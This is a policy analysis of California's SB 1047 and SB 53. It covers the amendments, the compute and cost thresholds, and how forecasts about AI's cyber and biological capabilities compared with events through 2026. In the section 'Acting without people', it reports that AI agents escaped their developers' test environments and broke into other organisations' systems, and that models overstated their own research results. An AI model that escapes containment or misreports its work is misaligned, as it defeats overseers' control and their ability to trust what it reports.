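Committee staff denied that the bill created a licensing regime. But the amendments they were proposing would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. That is fairly close to a licence, though the state would not have issued the certificate itself. The final text kept the audits but dropped the certificate.

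In August, Gandhi accused House Democrats of an outright falsehood for claiming that developers would have to follow testing guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency. He was right about the bill at that time, which only required developers to consider such guidance. But the claim was out of date, because until 20 June the bill had required developers without an exemption to "Implement all covered guidance", which included NIST's.

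### Which criticisms changed the bill?

The June changes on shutdown, fine-tuning and the cost of training followed complaints from startups and open-source developers. In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Wiener told Lawfare that he was generally positive about the amendments proposed by a company that had offered in writing to support the bill if he made them. Calvin credits industry, academics and open-source groups together for the August changes, but Brookings credits Anthropic with the main change to enforcement.

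Brookings incorrectly reports that, with that change, the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent. The final text limited fines under the main safety duties to violations that caused injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm could be far below the $500 million in the definition of critical harm. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, a court order to stop a violation, without first showing any of these harms. The 5 June text had required harm for injunctions but not for fines. Calvin adds that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, so Brookings may be nearly right in practice.

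Several other August amendments match earlier complaints:

- Wiener removed the penalty of perjury, which Andreessen Horowitz had attacked two weeks before.
- Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training, and instead had to record them before release.
- The planned Frontier Model Division disappeared, and an existing agency took over its main tasks.
- Safety plans and audit reports became exempt from public records requests, although developers now had to publish redacted copies.

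An amendment is poor evidence that the complaint behind it was accurate, because lawmakers can sensibly drop a clause that frightens people even if the fear is mistaken. Brookings thinks the false claim about proving safety probably helped get "reasonable assurance" removed, and the exaggerated claims about jail may have had a similar effect on the perjury clause.

Some corrections made the bill stricter. Foley & Lardner noticed in July that the ban on releasing dangerous models covered only commercial and public use, which left companies' in-house use unclear. The final text extended the ban to nearly any use besides training and testing. In June, committee staff found another gap, which opponents had no reason to point out. A developer could copy its own model to different hardware and claim that the copy was an exempt derivative.

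### What 10²⁶ FLOP costs

From 5 June, the bill applied to a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and those operations cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Orrick (2024), a law firm, quoted both thresholds in July. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour.

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

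69 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

A model just over the compute threshold would therefore also exceed the cost threshold, by about $39 million. That margin shrinks as the price per operation falls, whether because chips get cheaper or because they get faster at the same rent.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP | Computation that $100 million buys | Cost of fine-tuning with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
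| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | $42 million |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | $30 million |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | $21 million |
| $0.20 | $14 million | 7.2 × 10²⁶ | $4 million |

When computing time costs less than $1.44 an hour, the cost test determines whether SB 1047 applies. At 20 cents an hour, a startup could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP for $14 million and have no obligations under the bill. The bill would apply only if the startup used more than seven times as much computation.

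### Would the bill soon have covered startups?

The fear was reasonable in April, when the bill had no cost test and also covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. As chips and training methods improved, smaller and smaller companies would have been able to train such models. Brookings overlooks this clause when it writes that the original definition depended only on computing power.

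Andreessen Horowitz made the same argument in August, two months after Wiener had changed the definition. The firm called it a "virtual certainty", given Moore's Law, that the thresholds would soon cover "a large number of startups". It compared the thresholds to 1990s export controls on supercomputers, which would now apply to smartphones. The comparison fits a threshold based only on compute, but if a model must also exceed a minimum training cost, cheaper chips take companies out of the bill's reach.

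The firm also claimed that early-stage startups "routinely" exceeded $100 million in training costs, because many had raised more than that. The bill counted only the cost of computation for a single model, but a company that raises $100 million also has to pay for staff, failed experiments and serving its customers.

The submission also miscounted the models the bill covered. It named three that had passed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and predicted that the number covered would at least triple within a year. But 3 × 10²⁵ was the threshold for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. These three were new models, which needed 10²⁶ FLOP, and no publicly known model had reached that. The prediction should have started from zero, not three. The same figures contradict the committee staff's estimate that the threshold was roughly ten times the computation used to train any existing model. If three models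 had passed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold was at most about 3.3 times the computation used to train each of them.

On fine-tuning, however, the firm was right and Brookings was wrong. Wiener had said that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz replied that it covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", and Brookings called this a misreading. The bill had no cost test for fine-tuning until amendments later that August set a $10 million minimum. Before then, a company could have become a "developer" by spending $42 million on fine-tuning someone else's covered model if computing time cost $2 an hour, or $4 million if it cost 20 cents. But the firm was wrong to add that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The developer's duties fell on whoever did the original training or a large amount of fine-tuning, so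 a startup that made small changes had none of them.

Startups could still have come under the bill by spending more. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that training computation was growing 4.1 times a year. Training costs would therefore rise unless the price of computation fell by about three-quarters every year. With computation growing 4.1 times a year, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024 would have successors above 10²⁶ by mid-2025 and around 8 × 10²⁶ by December 2026. This projection covers only the size of the largest models, not how many companies build them. Public information doesn't allow an exact count of models and developers past 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, because most leading developers keep their training computation secret. They don't publish the figures needed for the cost test either. Since "soon" and "a large number" are also vague, the claim about startups can't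 be tested, but the reason the firm gave for it is wrong.

SB 53 has no training-cost threshold. Its heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue, but its lighter ones apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The smartphone comparison therefore fits the law California adopted better than the bill it was aimed at.

### Could a small model be more dangerous?

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He described the bill's coverage correctly. It would not have covered a biology model trained for $5 million, even if that model were better at designing pathogens than any chatbot.

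Staff had written in June that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP might one day be able to cause a critical harm. The final text let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the Legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold. At $2 an hour, lowering the compute threshold below 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have made no difference, because models trained with less compute than that would have cost less than $100 million. Falling prices would have raised that minimum each year. The April clause on similar performance would have covered some smaller models, at least those as capable in general as a large one. Wiener deleted it in the same amendment that added the cost threshold, so the amendment protected startups but also widened the gap that Newsom complained about.

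Newsom's prediction that such models "may emerge" has no date and can't be tested as worded. But a single small model that gave as much help with a weapon as the best large ones would confirm it.

He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is partly correct. The bill required a developer to have a safety plan and audits however its model was used, but it banned release only if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A model used only for basic tasks would seldom pose such a risk.

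Despite the objection to size thresholds, Newsom signed SB 53 a year later with the same 10²⁶ threshold. SB 53 requires much less of developers, so he may have thought a rough threshold mattered less there. But that law does not cover small, specialised models either.

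## What did submissions forecast about AI's abilities, and what happened?

Supporters of frontier AI laws forecast that AI would gain dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity within a few years. By December 2026, the cybersecurity forecasts had proved right, while the evidence on biology was mixed. Opponents made few dated forecasts, and those who called the dangers hypothetical usually didn't predict what would happen in 2025 or 2026. No public evidence tied an AI model to a disaster on the scale of SB 1047's critical harms. The scores therefore depend a good deal on whether a forecast was about what AI could do, what people would do with it, or how much damage would follow.

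### Amodei's two to three years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a Senate subcommittee a forecast about biological weapons on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI could supply the specialist knowledge for an attack that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The models of the time could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that in two to three years AI would be able to fill in "all the missing pieces" without appropriate guardrails. That period ran from July 2025 to July 2026.

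Amodei based his general view of progress on three growth rates. Developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year. Multiplying the three gives the yearly growth in what he called a system's power or intelligence:

slowest: 2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 5.7 times a year

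fastest: 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year

The total would grow about 32-fold in two years at the slowest rate and 8,000-fold in three years at the fastest. He did not explain how much growth a model would need to complete the missing steps, so the date depends on his team's judgement of where the trend was going.

Amodei's written forecast was about what models would be able to do without guardrails, but according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he left out that condition when he spoke at the hearing. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, had already said that witnesses expected "two years before we see" some of the most severe biological dangers. Blumenthal's version could easily be read as a prediction that attacks would happen, and a coder who worked from it would score Amodei on a claim he didn't make.

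Yoshua Bengio, who testified beside him, said human-level AI could arrive "within a few years or decades" and that he found the short end, about five years, really worrying. Almost any arrival date this century would fit that forecast, so it can't be tested.

### Warnings in the letters of 2024 and 2025

In its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic cited Amodei's testimony and wrote of a "strong likelihood" that AI would be capable of catastrophic harm "in the near future". On 21 August, it told Governor Newsom that its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts pointed to serious misuse "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years", or between August 2025 and August 2027. This window ended 13 months later than the one in Amodei's testimony.

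Strictly, "as little as" gives only an earliest date, so Anthropic could still defend the sentence if nothing had happened by August 2027. Later in the letter, it wrote more definitely that AI systems "are going to develop powerful capabilities" that people could misuse in areas like cybersecurity and biology.

Two weeks earlier, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) had written to Newsom and the Legislature's leaders in support of the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, they warned that dropping its basic measures would be a historic mistake. They expected this to become "even more evident within a year", when developers released a more capable generation of models. That generation arrived within the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, used about 12 times as much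 training computation as Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models available when the professors wrote.

Whether the mistake became more evident is a matter of opinion. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes the June 2025 report of Newsom's working group, which found that evidence "has grown" that models contribute to weapons risks from novices and to concerns about loss of control. A supporter of the veto could accept that finding and still think SB 1047 was a bad bill.

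The professors also saw "a real possibility" that, without appropriate precautions, some catastrophic risks "could emerge within years, rather than decades". We can already judge this claim against events if a risk emerges when a model gains the ability to cause harm, but we have to wait if it emerges only when people die.

Other supporters gave no dates. The AI company employees who backed SB 1047 wrote that severe risks "may soon" arrive, and named cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons, according to Axios. Geoffrey Hinton called the risks "very real" in a California State Senate press release but made no forecast. A year later, when SB 53 was on Newsom's desk, Stuart Russell said that AI "could potentially cause catastrophes in the near future".

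### When did Anthropic expect "powerful AI"?

In its submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, dated 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) defined "powerful AI" by four properties:

- it matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering;
- it can use every interface available to a person who does digital work, including the internet;
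- it can work through complex tasks by itself for hours, days or even weeks, and ask for clarification when it needs to;
- it can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

This is much easier to test than "human-level AI", although somebody still has to decide what counts as matching a Nobel Prize winner. The date is less clear, because Anthropic gave four versions of it in the same month.

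| Wording | Document | When the forecast would fail |
|---|---|---|
| "will be built during this Administration" | Anthropic, submission | January 2029 |
| "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Anthropic, submission | strictly never; end of 2027 on a natural reading |
| "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Anthropic, announcement of the submission | about spring 2027 |
| "perhaps as early as the end of 2026" | Anthropic, comment on the draft report of California's working group | no final date |

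The announcement sets the strictest test of the forecast, and the comment on California's report sets the loosest. In mid-2027, Anthropic's critics would quote the announcement and its defenders the submission.

The submission contains two other forecasts with dates. Anthropic expected "dramatic capability advancements" within two to four years, particularly in areas like biological weapons and cybersecurity. It also projected that by 2027 the computing clusters used to train a single frontier model would draw about five gigawatts. That deadline has not passed, unless "by 2027" means before the start of 2027.

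### What did "hypothetical" commit opponents to?

Both sides of the SB 1047 debate used the word "hypothetical", though it was especially popular with opponents. Anthropic's July letter called AI catastrophes "still hypothetical" while arguing that companies should be liable if one happened. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote of "hypothetical existential risks", and the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica testified about hypothetical risks and tests. The word meant that these things hadn't happened yet, so neither of them was making a forecast about the next two years. Lofgren's letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats, also cited the federal advice to monitor open models, which makes sense only if risks might arise.

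Bengio and colleagues attributed the phrase "science fiction" to "some AI investors" without naming any, so it can't be scored as a particular investor's forecast. In its March 2024 letter, Chamber of Progress used a similar phrase, "speculative fiction", and said fears of runaway models had "no basis in reality". The AI intrusions of 2026 count against that claim.

Eight groups called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical" in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) dates to 28 August. They pointed out, correctly as far as anyone knew, that nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. They also quoted research which concluded that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so "pose no existential threat to humanity".

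This may mean only that a finished model doesn't go on learning by itself, in which case it has no bearing on what the next model will be able to do. To reassure Newsom, the groups needed a stronger claim, that language models would not gain dangerous skills as developers improved them. That claim did imply a forecast for 2025 and 2026. Even so, it would not have addressed part of the bill, because a person can misuse a model that never learns independently.

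Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo relied on another piece of research. In their letter of 19 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats, a footnote states that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked a report of emergent capabilities, which are abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger. The analysis they cite, by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, argues that the suddenness often comes from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model passes only if it gets all of them right:

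90% success per step: 0.90²⁰ ≈ 12% of tasks completed

98% success per step: 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of tasks completed

The model improves gradually at each step, but its score on the whole task jumps. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, dangerous abilities should be easier to predict, because testers can track the success rate per step. Their paper gives no reason to think that the abilities won't appear. An attacker also cares about the whole task, because failing at the nineteenth step means not breaking in.

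Academics from nine California universities, including graduate students, instead criticised the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting" in a statement that CalChamber quoted in August 2024. Whether forecasting is scientific is a judgement, but the accuracy of forecasts can be checked, and the record in cybersecurity partly supports the academics' criticism.

### An opponent who forecast rapid growth

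In August 2024 Andreessen Horowitz forecast that the number of covered models would "likely at least triple within the year", a much more precise forecast than most opponents made. Its starting count of three used the bill's fine-tuning threshold, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but readers can still check the expected growth at that threshold.

Epoch AI's table from mid-2025 lists 11 released models at or above that level and a twelfth still in training. The number rose from three to 11 within twelve months, so the firm was right about the pace. If "within the year" meant by the end of 2024, the firm was too optimistic, since only six of the 11 were out by then. Epoch AI's computation estimates are also rough. Those inferred from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and several models are very close to the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which the firm counted among its three,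 is below the threshold at 2.1 × 10²⁵.

By Epoch AI's figures, the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold that did apply to new models, rose from zero to two by mid-2025. The two are Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Claude Opus 4. So the forecast has been partly right at best. Epoch AI projects that the number will keep growing, from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030.

### Cyberattacks

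Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, 19 months after its letter to Newsom. The project aims to secure important software with a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited such flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help, and combined several flaws into longer attacks.

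Anthropic said the model became good at breaking into software as a direct result of getting better at understanding and modifying complex software in general. This is close to the opposite of what the eight groups told Newsom.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model separately, which matters because a company's account of its own product isn't enough to settle that company's forecast. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Long attacks would be expected to show the larger gain, because small improvements in reliability at each step compound over a 20-step task.

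Two months later, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), partly in response to sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Some had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks without causing the same alarm. The review concludes that the jump in the ability to exploit flaws was real and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, because Project Glasswing's members reported many more flaws but were also spending far more on the search.

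IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models already had sophisticated cyber abilities throughout 2025, before Mythos Preview, and that Claude Opus 4.6 made a notable jump in February 2026. This earlier progress would support Anthropic's forecast even if the company had overstated what Mythos Preview could do.

Specialists underestimated how quickly AI's cyber abilities would grow. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that these abilities were doubling every eight months (2.8 times a year). By February 2026 it had changed the estimate to 4.7 months (5.9 times a year), and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that too. The academics who distrusted AI forecasting were right that its numbers were unreliable, but because these errors were underestimates, they give little reason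 to hope that the dangers were far away.

People have also misused AI for cyberattacks. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the blogger foxphilip compares two editions of the International AI Safety Report, which is written by an international panel of experts. The 2025 edition treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition described real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors.

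There has been less evidence of the damage. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (May 2026) reported that early fears of a surge in hacking looked overstated a month after the release. A month is a short time, and Anthropic had given the model mainly to organisations that wanted to fix flaws, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if criminals had it.

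### Biological weapons

Anthropic's own tests gave some support to Amodei's forecast before the forecast period began. In its submission to the White House, the company reported "concerning improvements" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to support aspects of biological weapons development. It said that voluntary exercises with the American and British AI institutes had confirmed its internal findings.

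The technical report, or system card, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training acquire such a weapon, and released it under stricter safeguards than any earlier model.

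A good plan does not guarantee a successful experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested 153 novices in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled part of the work of making a virus. About 5% of novices with language models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so a modest benefit is possible.

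These results are consistent if AI in 2025 was much better at explaining laboratory work than at helping a beginner do it. This evidence partly supports Amodei's forecast. AI filled in more of the missing knowledge than in 2023, but the laboratory trial provides no evidence that it filled in "all the missing pieces". The trial ended in August 2025, near the start of his forecast window, so it can't show how much the stronger models of 2026 would help. Anthropic's later forecast covers biology until August 2027 and is not yet due.

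### Acting without people

AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI got out of their developers' test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, but they caused nothing close to a critical harm.

AI was less impressive at inventing new ways to build AI. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a test of whether two models could devise a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the method.

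This matters for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI, because its definition includes computer science at the level of the best researchers. By late 2026 AI had proved mathematical results that specialists had sought for decades, and agents could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. So AI already meets parts of the definition. Epoch AI's test is a reason to doubt that it meets all of it, though a test on one research problem can't settle a claim about most disciplines. The forecast is not yet due, since even the strictest of Anthropic's four versions has a few months left.

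### The forecasts and their marks

The table gives each forecast a mark for December 2026. Where the wording could refer to either ability or harm, the mark is for ability. "Hedged" means the writer used a word like "may", "could" or "likely".

| Date | Author | Forecast | Window | Hedged | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei | without guardrails, AI fills in "all the missing pieces" for a biological attack | July 2025 to July 2026 | yes | partly borne out |
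| July 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, in Hendrix | human-level AI "within a few years or decades" | none | yes | untestable |
| March 2024 | Chamber of Progress | models out of control have "no basis in reality" | none | no | not borne out |
| August 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz | covered models at least triple | end of 2024, or August 2025 | yes | partly borne out |
| August 2024 | Bengio and colleagues | a more capable generation of models | August 2025 | no | borne out |
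| August 2024 | Bengio and colleagues | the mistake of dropping the bill's measures becomes more evident | August 2025 | no | untestable |
| August 2024 | Bengio and colleagues | some catastrophic risks emerge "within years" | no end date | yes | borne out, for cyberattacks |
| August 2024 | Zoe Lofgren, in House Science Committee Democrats | existential risks are "hypothetical" | none | no | untestable |
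| August 2024 | academic opponents, in CalChamber | forecasting AI risk is "unscientific" | none | no | untestable |
| August 2024 | Anthropic | powerful cyber abilities that people could misuse | August 2025 to August 2027 | date only | borne out |
| August 2024 | Anthropic | the same for biology | August 2025 to August 2027 | date only | not yet due |
| August 2024 | NetChoice and seven other groups | language models cannot "acquire new skills" | none | no | not borne out |
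| September 2024 | company employees, in Axios | models "may soon" pose severe biological and cyber risks | none | yes | partly borne out |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | powerful AI | late 2026 or early 2027 | no | not yet due |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | training one model takes about five gigawatts | 2027 | no | not yet due |
| September 2025 | Stuart Russell, in Office of Senator Scott Wiener | AI "could potentially" cause catastrophes soon | none | yes | untestable |

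Supporters' forecasts were more accurate than opponents', but the difference is smaller than it looks from a quick count. Of supporters' three successful forecasts, one was hedged, one was that AI companies would release better models, which few people doubted, and one had a flexible date. Opponents' two failed forecasts were both sweeping claims that a single counterexample could disprove. A second coder might well mark the claim about new skills as untestable by reading it as covering only what a finished model does by itself.

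### Ability, misuse and critical harm

Marking forecasts on AI's abilities favours the people who gave warnings. The next table shows how four claims would be marked if each had been about ability, actual misuse, or a critical harm.

| Claim | Ability | Misuse | Critical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, biology by July 2026 | partly borne out | not borne out | not borne out |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks by August 2027 | borne out | partly borne out | not yet due |
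| Bengio and colleagues, risks "within years" | borne out | partly borne out | not yet due |
| NetChoice, harms "entirely theoretical" | not borne out | partly borne out | borne out |

Forecasts of misuse in cybersecurity get only partial marks because people can disagree about whether the known attacks were serious enough. There is no publicly known case of a large biological attack carried out with AI's help. Opponents were right about critical harm up to December 2026, because nobody had publicly traced mass casualties, or $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, to the kind of attack that SB 1047 described.

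Amodei and Anthropic forecast what AI would make possible, so the first column is the fair test of their forecasts. The eight groups wrote about harms, so the last column is the fairest test of their phrase "entirely theoretical". Judged this way, a warning and a dismissal can both be correct, as they were in cybersecurity. But the dismissal was wrong if the groups meant that the abilities would stay theoretical too, which their remark about new skills suggests.

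### Safeguards and the missing disaster

Amodei's forecast applied only if developers didn't put appropriate guardrails in place, and several added some. By July 2023 Anthropic had trained its model to refuse more of the dangerous requests about biology and had built systems to detect users who broke its rules. It later tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and restricted Mythos Preview. The lack of a disaster could mean that these measures worked, that the danger was never very great, that few people tried, or that it is still early.

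A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the missing disaster can reveal. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real. If it is real and there are no safeguards, the chance of a disaster by the end of 2026 is 20%. If it isn't real, the chance is zero. After a period without a disaster, Bayes' rule gives:

without safeguards: (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

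Now suppose that safeguards would cut the chance of a disaster from 20% to 4%:

with safeguards: (0.5 × 0.96) / (0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%

The reader's estimate hardly moves from 50% in the second case, so the quiet years since 2024 don't give opponents much support. But supporters shouldn't be able to credit the safeguards for every quiet year, or no outcome would ever count against them. Tests of ability avoid this problem because researchers can turn off a model's safeguards and see what it would do for somebody who got around them.

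The forecasts can also be checked against models with weak safeguards. In early 2025, Anthropic told the White House that DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download, answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic also judged that R1 had no abilities that directly threatened national security. Because R1 could give little dangerous help, its safe release is poor evidence about what would happen if a more capable model had equally weak safeguards.

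That may be changing in cybersecurity. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discusses a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think powerful offensive abilities can be kept from malicious actors. If they are right, restrictions like those on Mythos Preview only give defenders time to fix their software, and a lack of serious attacks after that time would be much better evidence for the sceptics than the record so far.

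## What did submissions say the laws would cost, and what happened?

Opponents of frontier AI laws warned of heavy costs but seldom gave a figure. The economic study that the California Chamber of Commerce publicised against SB 1047 contains no estimate of compliance costs. In Europe, a think tank did publish a figure, €31 billion, but the researchers whose data it had used called this a gross exaggeration. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and there is still no public total of what companies have spent complying with it. California's AI industry shows no clear sign of leaving. Supporters' promises have a mixed record too, since SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report a hack by its own AI agents.

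### The study against SB 1047

*Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a 12 August slide deck by the consultancy Encina Advisors, concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave if SB 1047 became law. Nine days later, CalChamber presented the result to its members in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024).

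Encina argued that startups could not be sure the bill's $100 million threshold excluded them, and that large companies might be unable to affirm that their models were safe, because researchers had found an attack that got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots. The point about startups came from a June interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, which raised the question of whether salaries and data counted towards the $100 million. By then the bill counted only the cost of computation.

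The analysts never got from uncertainty to a number. They did not estimate the price of a safety plan or an audit, or how many companies would go. They listed what California had in 2023, including 52.6% of the world's investment in AI startups (in the Bay Area alone) and $1.86 billion of state income tax from 111,259 workers in one "AI-related" industry. That industry is research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, apart from nanotechnology and biotechnology, so many of these people don't work on AI. A forecast of the lost tax would need two more figures:

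lost tax = $1.86 billion × share of the workers who are in AI × share of those who leave

The state would lose about $37 million a year if 20% worked in AI and 10% of those left, and the full $1.86 billion if all of them worked in AI and left. Encina gave neither percentage, so its conclusion is consistent with almost any loss.

The analysts also wrote that California's capital gains taxes had risen from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, "a 32% increase", when the correct figure is 132%. The error makes California's growth look smaller, so it didn't help the opponents' case, but CalChamber reprinted it.

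Encina thought that companies that left California would most likely move to other American states, in which case those states would have gained much of what California lost. Moving might not have helped the companies, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, as Senator Wiener had pointed out in July.

The Chamber's own statements included no figures for compliance costs either. In February 2025, after the veto, CalChamber (2025) wrote that compliance costs and the risk of liability would have had a "potentially devastating impact on the entire AI ecosystem".

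Anthropic, which would have had to comply, reached a very different judgement. It told Governor Newsom in August 2024 that the burden was probably feasible "for companies like ours", given the importance of preventing catastrophic misuse. It still objected to the short deadline for reporting incidents, the checks on cloud customers and whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse, but it expected these burdens to be manageable if the state enforced the law judiciously. Neither side gave a cost estimate. Anthropic had a better basis for its judgement than Encina because it already had a safety plan similar to the ones the bill required.

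### Hours of work under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

OpenAI argued against state requirements in an August 2025 letter to Newsom. The company wrote that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot", according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, which excludes nearly all early-stage teams.

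In a fiscal analysis of SB 53, California legislative staff expected the state Department of Justice to need an amount "likely in the low millions of dollars annually". This is a cost to taxpayers and does not include companies' spending.

In AEI's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, the policy researcher Will Rinehart describes asking several language models to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. He had complained in March 2025 that the economic impact of AI regulation was "largely unexplored" (Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*). The unverified *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a model-written estimate that may or may not be one of his, gives 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 in each later year.

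Suppose an hour of a compliance officer's or lawyer's time costs $200:

first year: 2,100 to 2,800 hours × $200 = $420,000 to $560,000

later years: 1,200 to 1,600 hours × $200 = $240,000 to $320,000

Compliance would have taken one or two people. The original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computation for frontier models, so the first year of compliance would have cost them about 0.5% of that threshold.

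Such estimates deserve little weight. Rinehart tested his method on three other sets of AI rules and found that the models' estimates were often close to the official projections, though their continuing costs were higher. But the official projections are themselves forecasts, and the models' training data may have included them. Estimates based on hours of paperwork also leave out delays, computation for tests and the cost of lawsuits. Still, the result fits badly with the warning in American Innovators Network's *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY* that the act would "Crush small startups", since the act would not cover startups that spent less than $100 million on computation.

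### The €31 billion estimate

The best-documented dispute about costs took place in Europe. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that is part of ITIF, published Benjamin Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* Mueller estimated that the proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. He drew on a study that the research institute CEPS and two partners did for the European Commission.

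The CEPS researchers replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused their figures. They had estimated that compliance would add up to 17% to the cost of a high-risk AI system, but he had apparently applied the 17% to all AI investment. They had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%.

Dividing €31 billion by 17% gives the total investment that his estimate implies, about €182 billion over five years. The rest follows from the share of it that the law covers:

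cost = €182 billion × share that is high-risk × 17%

| Assumption | Share that is high-risk | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller's total | 100% | €31 billion |
| Sectors that Mueller called high-risk | 35% | €10.8 billion |
| Commission, upper end | 15% | €4.6 billion |
| CEPS | 10% | €3.1 billion |
| Commission, lower end | 5% | €1.5 billion |
| CEPS, if companies already do half of what the law requires | 10% | €1.5 billion |

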